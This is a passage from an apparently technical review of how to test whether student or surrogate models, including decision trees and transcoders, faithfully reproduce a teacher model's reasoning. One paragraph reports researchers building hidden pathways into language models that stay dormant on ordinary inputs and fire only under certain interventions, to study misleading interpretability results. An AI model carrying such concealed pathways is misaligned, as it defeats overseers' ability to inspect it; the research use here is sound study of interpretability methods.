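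Prediction fidelity is still useful for shortlisting candidates, because pairs that scored higher on it also tended to score higher on attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For a student trained to copy its teacher, the evaluator should measure attribution fidelity directly and run the same deletions on the control trained on true labels. If the control's responses to deletions match the teacher's as closely as the student's do, copying has not brought the student closer to the teacher's reasons.

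An average can also hide which individual cases are safe to explain. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. They ranked prompts by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. For that top third, a random choice would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence instead did not help.

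The method was much weaker on mistakes. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the two had the same top sentence on only 40% to 49% of prompts, even in the top third. Someone who challenges a decision usually suspects a mistake, and a stand-in that does not make the same mistake is a poor guide to what caused it.

### Comparing feature attributions with ShapGAP

For tables of data, many evaluators compare SHAP values instead of deleting parts of the input one by one. SHAP starts from the model's average output and adds the features of a case one at a time, in every possible order. The average effect that a feature has on the output when it joins is its SHAP value. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, introduced ShapGAP, which measures how far apart the two models' SHAP values are:

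ShapGAP = (1/n) Σ d(φ_T(x), φ_S(x)),

where φ(x) is the list of SHAP values for case x and d is a distance between lists. With the ordinary straight-line distance, the score depends on the size of every contribution. With the cosine distance, it depends only on their proportions. Identical attributions give 0.

The tests of ShapGAP used breast-cancer diagnoses and German credit records, with a random forest as the teacher. A logistic regression matched the forest's labels more often than any of the decision trees, yet its ShapGAP was much larger. An evaluator using only the agreement rate would therefore choose the logistic regression, while one using ShapGAP would choose a tree. Part of the difference may come from units, because standard SHAP software by default explains a logistic regression in log-odds and a random forest in probabilities. Numbers on different scales are far apart even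 if the models rely on the same features. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing how the two models rank the features.

ShapGAP also depends on what SHAP does with a feature that has not yet joined. Most models can't run with an empty field, so something has to fill it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes several choices, including a fixed neutral value, a value from a random case, and a value from a case that resembles this one in the features already known. The last two give very different results for the bank. Take an applicant who missed a payment and has a letter on file, and code refusal as 1:

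| Filling for the absent feature | Teacher: payment, letter | Student: payment, letter | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any applicant | 0.78, 0 | 0, 0.79 | 1.11 |
| From applicants with the same known feature | 0.44, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.46 | 0.16 |

With the first method, SHAP gives all the credit to the feature each model uses, so the gap is large. With the second, the letter gets credit in the teacher's explanation because it carries information about missed payments, even though the teacher doesn't use letters. The gap almost vanishes, and it would be exactly zero if the two features always coincided. A low ShapGAP is therefore evidence that the two models use the same features only if the evaluator fills in absent features independently of the others.

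Some problems remain even with careful filling. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reports that, for some models, even exactly calculated SHAP values mislead about which features have more influence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effect of changing each feature directly. The correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28 for the size of a feature's effect and indistinguishable from zero for its direction. Features inside a language model differ from columns in a loan file, but the result is a reason to confirm a ShapGAP with some real interventions.

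Another check is to add a feature with a known effect to the data and see whether the student's explanations recover that effect. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that explanations are hard to evaluate because nobody has a correct one to compare them with. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added an artificial price feature with a known effect to sales-style forecasting data, then calculated SHAP values from the student. The values correlated with the true effects at 0.961. This result is encouraging for the method, though a single strong feature is easier to recover than one of several that are nearly identical.

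### Swapping internal states

Changing the input cannot distinguish two models that compute the same function in different ways, because their outputs match on every input. Suppose one network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, while another adds the last two and then the first. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to examine their internal computation. For example, the evaluator can run both networks on 1, 2, 3 but replace each network's intermediate sum with the one it computes on 4, 5, 7. The first network then outputs 9 + 3 = 12, and the second outputs 1 + 12 = 13.

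Replacing an internal value with the value from another input is an interchange intervention, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses it to test whether a simple model describes a network's internal steps. Suppose a bank's student works in two steps. It first decides whether an applicant is overstretched, meaning that debts exceed half of income, and then refuses overstretched applicants who have no savings. The evaluator suspects that a particular group of the teacher's neurons represents "overstretched". Ann is overstretched and has no savings, while Ben is not overstretched. The test goes as follows:

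1. Run the teacher on Ben and record the values of those neurons.
2. Run the teacher on Ann, but replace the values of those neurons with Ben's.
3. Run the student on Ann, but replace its "overstretched: yes" with Ben's "no".
4. Check whether both models give the same decision.

The student now approves Ann. If the neurons do what the evaluator suspects, the teacher approves her too. The share of swaps on which the two models match is the interchange intervention accuracy. When it reaches 100% over all possible swaps, the student is a causal abstraction of the teacher, meaning each of its steps corresponds to something in the teacher that has the same effects. Swaps between two overstretched applicants shouldn't change either model's decision, so the models match on these swaps whenever they already agree. The evaluator should therefore report separate results for swaps that ought to change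 the decision.

A high score on these swaps is evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the student reaches its output by the same internal steps as the teacher. This is a stronger claim than attribution fidelity, which concerns which parts of the input move the output. Ordinary training on a teacher's outputs does nothing to ensure mechanistic faithfulness. *CAuSE* (2025) contrasts such training with interchange intervention training, which also rewards one model for responding to internal swaps as the other does. No one has matched the steps of most small trees to parts of a network, so the test suits students built with such a match in mind, including transcoders, which imitate individual parts of a language model.

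Similar internals are not enough to show that two models have the same reasons for their answers. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the processing of another. Average attention to the parts of a prompt was very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.904. Yet one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's attributions, with a median r² of 0.002. It predicted the size of a deletion's effect, ignoring direction, slightly better.

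Swaps can also mislead, because the evaluator chooses how to match the student's steps to the teacher's neurons, and the search for a match can be so flexible that it always succeeds. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted search can match any network to any algorithm. They then reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with language models that had random parameters and could not do the task. Restricting the search to linear combinations of neurons avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks store information in that form. Whatever the restriction, the placebo network is a useful check, because if a method finds the student's steps in a random network, finding them in the teacher is not good evidence that the teacher uses them.

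A swap can also produce the right answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence, so the models behaved as before, but some swaps activated them. Because Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, they knew exactly which successful swaps had depended on them.

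The usual safeguard is to measure how far the swapped internal state is from naturally occurring states. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying misleading swaps. Liu and Chen instead restricted later neurons to the values they take on ordinary inputs and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when a hidden pathway had pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. They describe the latter case as unsolved.

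How often this happens in ordinary models is less clear. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in a test of subject-verb agreement, but only when the researchers kept the search out of the part of the network that seemed to perform the task.

### Inputs that neither model was built for

The main objection to deletion tests is that they create inputs unlike anything in the training data. A model may respond arbitrarily to a loan file with an empty income field or a sentence with a missing verb. Two models may therefore respond differently to such an input even if they use the same evidence on normal ones, or respond alike only because neither handles it properly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports this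 criticism, and Chlenski and colleagues accept that it applies to their deletions. The problem may partly explain why attribution fidelity is so much lower for words, since removing one word often damages the grammar without removing much evidence.

One reply is to train the model on altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that language classifiers trained on inputs with parts removed remained much more accurate when tested on such inputs. This is a good solution for a developer who will deploy the retrained model, but an auditor can't use it, because retraining produces a different teacher from the one that made the decisions. For models that nobody can retrain, the paper recommends hiding words from the model's attention or replacing them with its standard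 mask symbol, a placeholder already used in training many language models.

Auditors can often use realistic pairs instead. In the bank's records, 30 applicants missed a payment but have no letter, and 760 have neither a missed payment nor a letter. If an auditor pairs real applicants from the two groups who match on every other recorded feature, each pair differs only in the missed payment. The teacher gives the two applicants different decisions and the student gives them the same one, which correctly shows that the student does not use the missed payment as the teacher does. For text, an editor can rewrite a sentence to state the opposite fact in normal English.

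Any values the evaluator has to make up should stay within valid ranges and fit the other fields. Common generators often break these rules, as Burger found with census records. Even valid values can produce an unusual file if they separate two features that always occur together, such as a missed payment and a late fee in the bank's records. The evaluator needs such a file to tell an applicant whether waiving the fee would change the decision, but a manager who wants to know how the model treats routine applications can reasonably treat the missed payment and the fee as one feature.

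Testing several kinds of input change guards against a result that is specific to one kind. Chlenski and colleagues also replaced the instructions at the start of the prompt, which leaves the whole input readable. They tried ten alternative sets of instructions on 400 difficult reasoning questions. Average prediction fidelity was 0.480, but the average r² between the models' responses to the new instructions was 0.092. A comparable deletion test on the same benchmark had a median r² of 0.145. Damaged inputs therefore can't be the only reason these models respond differently.

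The result also depends on the strength of the change. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits from 512 units to 256, then swapped internal values between images in both versions. When each of the 256 units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the compressed and original networks gave the same prediction in 98.4% of tests. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in only 55.9%. Each figure is accurate for its own set of interventions, and Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong ones.

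Asiaee also gives a formula for the number of tests. To estimate a share to within ε either way with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to run

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

randomly chosen tests. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 740. The formula holds only if the evaluator fixes the number in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs a wider interval designed for repeated checking.

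### Which test supports which claim

| Claim | Test that can support it | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The student predicts the teacher's output on cases like these | Agreement rate or prediction fidelity on fresh cases | The control's score, and results within each true answer |
| Both models depend on a particular feature when the others stay fixed | Changing that feature alone in both models | Size and direction of each response, and how realistic the changed inputs are |
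| The student correctly predicts what the teacher would have decided if the facts had been different | Changing the feature together with its consequences | Which other features the evaluator changed, and why |
| Both models respond alike to the evidence in general | Attribution fidelity over many parts of many inputs | Noise floor, ceiling, slope and the kind of change |
| Both models divide the credit among features in the same way | ShapGAP | Units, and the method of filling absent features |
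| A group of the teacher's neurons does the job of one step in the student | Interchange interventions on that step | Limits on the search for a match, a random network's score and the strength of the swaps |
| The student is mechanistically faithful | Interchange interventions on every step | All of the above for swaps, and a check that ordinary inputs use the same pathways |

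## Agreement when readable parts replace parts of a language model

A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands of candidates, and no decision tree small enough to read could copy it. Researchers therefore build a student by swapping some of the model's internal parts for readable parts trained to imitate them. They call the result a replacement model. If the swap works, a person can read the steps the replacement model takes to reach its answer and use them to explain the original.

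Agreement is again the first check, because a replacement model that makes different predictions is unlikely to be taking the original's steps. The usual agreement rate is the share of prompts on which both models rank the same next word first. (Strictly, the models predict tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.)

### Transcoders

Most language models are stacks of layers, and most layers have two parts. Attention carries information from one word to another. A block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the information at each word separately. Both parts add their results to a running list of numbers for each word, and later layers use that list as input.

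A transcoder is a student of one MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and imitates its output y in two steps:

a = JumpReLU(W₁x)

ŷ = W₂a

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned parameters, and JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. Each number in a is the activity of one feature. A transcoder has many more features than the MLP has neurons, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active on any one word. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes early transcoders for models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

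With a separate transcoder for every layer, explanations can become long, because language models often pass the same information from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one explanation contained a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided such chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer l is therefore a sum over all layers k up to l:

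ŷ(l) = Σ W(k→l) a(k)

On the Copenhagen prompt, this reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

Researchers run the replacement model by leaving attention as it is and replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's approximation. If they also hold the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. They can then draw a graph of which features raised or lowered which others as the model produced its answer.

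### What agreement on half the prompts means

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. The replacement model built with it ranked the same next word first as the original model on 50% of prompts. Random guessing would match far less often, because the models choose from a whole vocabulary.

The researchers kept only prompts on which the original model's prediction was correct and its confidence was below 80%, which removed words that were too easy to guess. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Because the original model was right on every prompt, agreement equaled the replacement model's accuracy, so the test could not show whether the replacement model repeats the original's mistakes.

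Unlike a decision tree, a replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers. Some of its agreement with the original comes from those layers, so the measurement needs a control that keeps them too. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders agreed with the original more often than per-layer transcoders did.

A tougher control uses the model's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction to the result. Across several models, the sparsified models matched the original's next-word probabilities more closely than per-layer transcoders did. The transcoders still reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately, so some of what they reproduced made no difference to the predictions.

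Small errors in each layer can add up to a wrong word. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder imitated the MLPs with an average error of about 11.5%. Each error changes the input to the next layer, so the transcoder then has to work with numbers unlike those in its training data.

### Why a later figure of 98.7% is not comparable

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied how language models store and retrieve facts about a user. They divided the work into three operations: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding what to do with it, and answering a question from memory. Their replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, agreed with the original on 98.7% of prompts. They tested 50 prompts for each operation, so this is 148 of 150, with a Wilson interval of 95.3% to 99.6%. Sampling error can't explain the difference from 50%, but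 the tests differed in almost every other respect:

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 0.6B, 28 layers |
| Readable parts | One cross-layer transcoder | A separate transcoder for each layer |
| Prompts | Varied passages of text | Three fixed templates |
| Original's confidence | Below 80% | No limit reported |
| Agreement on the next word | 50% | 98.7% |

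The templates leave the model little choice about the next word. The decision prompts instruct it to pick ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE, and they end exactly where that word belongs. The two agreement rates are therefore not directly comparable, because the other rate was measured on text where the next word is harder to predict.

The replacement models may also have been of different kinds. To study a single prompt, researchers often freeze the attention patterns and add a correction to each layer for the transcoder's error on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this a local replacement model. Its output matches the original's exactly by construction, so its agreement rate is uninformative. The 50% comes from a model without these corrections. Mao and colleagues also use corrected models for their explanations, but they do not say in their description of the agreement test whether they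 removed the corrections. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original's probabilities was only 0.0004, which would be unsurprising if the corrections were still there.

They use the 98.7% agreement to support a claim about mechanism. In this small model, removing the ten most important features for extracting facts or answering questions had no detectable effect, and they argue that the high agreement rules out a poor transcoder as the reason. High agreement doesn't rule this out, because a transcoder can match the outputs while spreading one of the original's steps over hundreds of features, and removing ten would then do little. In a larger model, Qwen-3 8B, the number of features removed mattered. Removing ten lowered the probability of the model's answer by 22 percentage points more than removing random features did, and removing 100 raised that difference to 36 points.

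The same replacement model can get very different scores depending on how researchers run it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the parameters of a small four-layer model into about 10,000 active parts. They scored the replacement by how much of the original's training a model would need to predict text as well as the replacement does. With every part switched on, the score was 82%. With only the parts rated important for each word switched on, it fell to between 8% and 12%, depending on how strict the rating was. An explanation names only the important parts, so it should be judged by the lower scores. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues mention an earlier score of 10% for GPT-4, but researchers had replaced only one layer in that test.

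### A perfect match on all sixteen inputs

Even 100% agreement would not show how the original works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Write ReLU(v) for v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer computes

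e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The values g and h do the same job for c and d. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four detected inputs in which a pair matched.

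The network needs e, f, g and h, and it fails if the connection between the layers is cut, but somebody reading this replacement model would conclude that the network gets from the inputs to the answer in one step. Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false, so e and g are both 1 and the answer is 1. Setting e to 0 inside the network changes the answer to 0, but it has no effect on the lookup table's answer, which does not depend on e.

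The usual training penalty encourages this shortcut. The penalty for each active feature is the combined size of everything it writes, calculated as the square root of the sum of squares. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, while four separate features, one per layer, add 4 in total. Using one early feature for several layers therefore lowers the penalty, even if the original does new work in each of them. Per-layer transcoders can't use this shortcut, and when the researchers trained them on the same network, they recovered both steps. They also agreed perfectly with the original, so an evaluator could not have used agreement to decide which explanation to believe.

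Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk on the Copenhagen prompt. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer version does not show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the shorter cross-layer explanation misdescribes the model's steps.

The evidence from full language models is less clear. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also examined how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer explanation combined features for forms of "sell" with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing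 the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer explanation had no such verb features and looked like pure memorisation of the text. Nobody knows the model's true steps, so either explanation could be right, but the experiment with the made-up licence favours the per-layer one.

### A repeated example and a false memory

A transcoder can also go wrong within a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

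yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

In the training data, each xᵢ was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data found almost exactly the two units per number in the formula. Olah then changed the data so that 5% of the examples were copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder memorised p, even though the network does not treat it specially. It developed an extra feature that detected p as a whole and output the answer for it, and the ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they stayed off on p.

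The penalty on activity is again responsible, because three ordinary features have to be active to handle p, while one memorising feature can handle it alone. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on how often the point was repeated multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

A small change to the input reveals the problem, though comparing outputs on p does not. In a simplified version, suppose that near p the transcoder computes each of the first three outputs as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p, each of these outputs is 1, which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

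Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, trains the transcoder to respond to small changes as the network does. The Jacobian is the table of those responses, with one row for each output and one column for each input:

| At p | Network: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Transcoder: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Change in y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Change in y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

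Training then adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the tables, which is 6 here. Computing the full tables for a real layer would be very expensive. It is enough to choose a random direction v and compare how the two respond to a small step that way,

‖J(network)v − J(transcoder)v‖²,

because the average over many random directions is proportional to the full penalty. In effect, this runs a tiny intervention on every training example. In Olah's experiment it removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features for the three numbers stayed slightly distorted.

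Olah presents the whole note as preliminary, and the remedy has a loophole. Adding features that are barely active but respond steeply improves a transcoder's Jacobian while adding little activity. A perfect match between the Jacobians may also be undesirable. Researchers believe that language models store more concepts than they have neurons, so a concept may be spread over, say, ten neurons that also help to represent other things. The Jacobian then contains one strong response that belongs to the concept and nine weak ones that are by-products, and a good transcoder should leave out the by-products.

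Shabalin and Piotrowski scored how well the Jacobians of existing transcoders match those of the original, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same pattern of responses. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoders scored only about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from features that had copied a single neuron of the original, and the remaining features scored about 0.05 by themselves. Some mismatch is expected if Olah is right about by-products, but the remaining features were also unstable. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained alike except for their random starting values, shared only about 22,000 features. So non-uniqueness is a problem for these students as well as for decision trees.

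An evaluator can use this result by checking which features in an explanation correspond to a neuron. In a test of addition on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contribution of such features reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at cross-layer transcoders for two small models and found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They take this as a hint that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combines the work of several layers would not resemble any single neuron either.

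### Changing the original model

Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might use different mechanisms from the original model, so they treat each explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original. They calculate what an MLP's output would be if a feature were weaker or stronger, insert that output into the original model, and run the remaining layers.

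In one explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit and other paths estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The separate paths seem to be real, though the explanation does not predict every answer.

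They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the true response. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so an explanation that spans many layers needs more testing than one that covers a single step.

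Larger transcoders matched the original model's next word more often but were slightly less faithful, meaning that their responses to changes were less like the original's. A researcher who chose the transcoder with the highest agreement rate would therefore have chosen one of the less faithful ones.

Some successful interventions prove little. If feature A acts directly on feature B in the graph, suppressing A in the original model will lower B almost automatically, because B's value is calculated from A's output. Later effects are more informative, such as whether a later feature C also falls and the predicted word changes. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they usually picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a feature affects the answer in the predicted direction, but they are weak evidence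 of how strong that effect is in normal use.

The tests also leave out attention, because the researchers hold it fixed. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for words that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step happened in attention.

### How much mechanistic faithfulness matters

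Olah gives a reason to think that a transcoder's computation cannot differ very much from the original's. A transcoder has to match the original after every layer, and it has only one simple step to do it. Two sorting programs that had the same contents in memory after every operation would probably be the same program. The argument is good when applied to per-layer transcoders, although the absolute-value example shows that one step leaves enough room for a false memory. It is much weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because a feature in the first layer can write the second layer's answer. This is how the lookup table matched the Boolean network after both layers and still skipped a step.

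One commenter on the Boolean study cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Georg Lange, who worked on the study, replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, because two models can give the same output for every input and still compute it in different steps.

The Boolean function itself supports Lange's point. A hand-built lookup table can compute it in one step as

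ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3).

This formula gives the same answer as the two-step network when all the inputs are from −1 to 1, including fractions. They differ only outside that range. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network returns 1 and the formula returns 0. An evaluator who tested thousands of fractional inputs within that range would find perfect agreement and might wrongly conclude that the formula and the network follow the same steps.

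The commenter's standard is reasonable for predicting the model's output, provided the tests cover the inputs that will occur, but it is not enough for changing the model. For example, an engineer who deleted the Boolean network's second layer because the transcoder never used it would break the network.

Bushnaq and colleagues split up the original model's own parameters instead of building a separate imitation. They call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. Their stricter requirement is that the model should behave the same when the parts that supposedly don't matter are switched off in any combination, including combinations chosen to do damage. This makes it harder for a method to invent a part for just one example, since that part would interfere when switched on elsewhere. Their model passes only a mild version of the test. After 20 steps of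 searching for a damaging combination, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions had collapsed. They doubt that a faithful explanation would need to survive every such attack, but they leave open how much it should survive.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms. They call matching outputs "a behavioral criterion", which treats two mechanisms as equally faithful whenever their outputs are the same in every test. A readable part of the transcoder might therefore correspond to nothing in the original model. The Boolean example shows they are right about agreement rates. The objection has less force against Ameisen and colleagues, who judge faithfulness by how the models respond to changes as well as by agreement.

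Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions on the original model add independent evidence. Their example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The explanation showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder misdescribed the original, the effects it predicts would tend not to appear, so this result counts in its favour. But the feature they changed still came from the transcoder. The change may have altered more in the original than the idea of Texas, or worked through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as some swaps did in Liu and Chen's experiments.

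## Analysing the cases on which the two models disagree

Before putting the system to use, an analyst with true labels for a test set can learn a lot from the disagreement set, the inputs on which teacher and student give different predictions. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one of the models is right about each of these inputs, so the analyst can work out how often the teacher is right.

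### Which model is right

Let a be the teacher's accuracy, b the student's accuracy and d the disagreement rate, which is one minus the agreement rate. Write t for the share of all inputs on which only the teacher is right, and s for the share on which only the student is right. Inputs that both models get right add equally to the two accuracies, and inputs that both get wrong add nothing, so

t − s = a − b.

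Exactly one model is right in each disagreement, so

t + s = d.

Adding the two equations gives t = (d + a − b)/2. Dividing by d gives the teacher's share of correct answers in the disagreement set:

t/d = (1 + (a − b)/d)/2.

For TREPAN on heart disease, this is (1 + 0.027/0.059)/2 = 0.73. The figures that Craven and Shavlik published for their four data sets give:

| Data set | Disagreements (approximate) | Teacher right | Student right | Teacher's accuracy where the models agree |
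|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18 of 303 | 73% | 27% | 85% |
| Promoters | 67 of 468 | 60% | 40% | 96% |
| Protein coding | 1,520 of 20,000 | 68% | 32% | 96% |
| Voting | 18 of 435 | 67% | 33% | 93% |

The tree is less accurate than the network on every data set, but it is right in a quarter to two fifths of the cases on which they disagree. The network is also much less accurate when the two disagree. On the promoters data set, its accuracy is 96% when the tree agrees with it and 60% when the tree does not.

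When the two models disagree on only a few cases, the estimated share in which the network is right is imprecise. On heart disease, the network was right in about 13 of 18 disagreements, and Wilson's formula gives a confidence interval of 49% to 88% for that share. On protein coding, the interval is narrower, at 65% to 70%.

With more than two labels, the models can disagree and both be wrong. If this happens on a share u of all inputs, the teacher's share of correct answers among the disagreements falls to (1 + (a − b − u)/d)/2, where a and b are the teacher's and student's accuracies and d is the share of all inputs on which they disagree.

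### Whether the student should copy mistakes

When the teacher gets a case wrong, a student that gives the right answer gains accuracy but loses agreement with the teacher, and a student that copies the error does the opposite. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. A single such case is enough to create it. A student that was right about every heart patient would agree with the network on only 84.5% of them, compared with 94.1% for TREPAN.

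Researchers at the time usually scored a student on both its accuracy and its agreement with the network. Zhou objected that the two measures serve different purposes. Zhou argued that someone who wants an accurate, readable model to use should ignore agreement, because the network is only a tool for training that model. If the goal is instead to understand the network, researchers should ignore accuracy and should not welcome a student that is more accurate than the network.

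In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley takes the same view of programs that act step by step, and sees no coherent compromise between the two purposes. In one example, decision trees were trained to copy car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the originals on over 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Small differences matter more in driving because each action changes the situations the car meets next.

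Zhou and Bewley are right that the purpose should decide what the student is trained to do. But an analyst who only wants to understand the teacher still needs the true labels to tell which disagreements are also mistakes by the teacher.

Agreement and accuracy can also improve together. If TREPAN's promoter tree matched the network everywhere, it would correct about 40 mistakes and make about 27 new ones, so its accuracy would rise. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) tested a new way of training copies. At one setting, the classification errors of neural-network copies fell by 7% to 17% on average, but their disagreement with the originals rose by 4% to 8%. At the best setting for each measure, both errors and disagreement fell on average.

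### Counting by label, group and cost

In the fraud example used earlier, the bank's two models disagree on 30 of 1,000 payments. Suppose investigators establish which of those payments were fraudulent:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher flags | 8 | 12 |
| Only the student flags | 3 | 7 |

Each model is right on 15 of the 30 payments on which they disagree, so they are equally accurate. But if a missed fraud costs the bank £500 and a wrongly blocked payment costs £20, the teacher's mistakes cost £1,740 (3 missed frauds and 12 blocked payments) and the student's cost £4,140 (8 missed frauds and 7 blocked payments). The models treat the other 970 payments identically, so the teacher would also be £2,400 cheaper over all 1,000.

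The analyst should repeat the count for each subgroup. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues point out in *What Changed?* that an updated model can differ from its predecessor on some segments of the data with no change in overall accuracy, and so can a student from its teacher. The formula for the teacher's share works within a group if a, b and d all come from that group. An analyst who tries dozens of groups will find some striking results by chance, and should use new cases to check any that might affect a decision.

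### Describing where the models disagree

If the student is a decision tree, the analyst can start by counting the disagreements in each leaf. A leaf with many disagreements contains inputs that the teacher distinguishes but the student treats alike.

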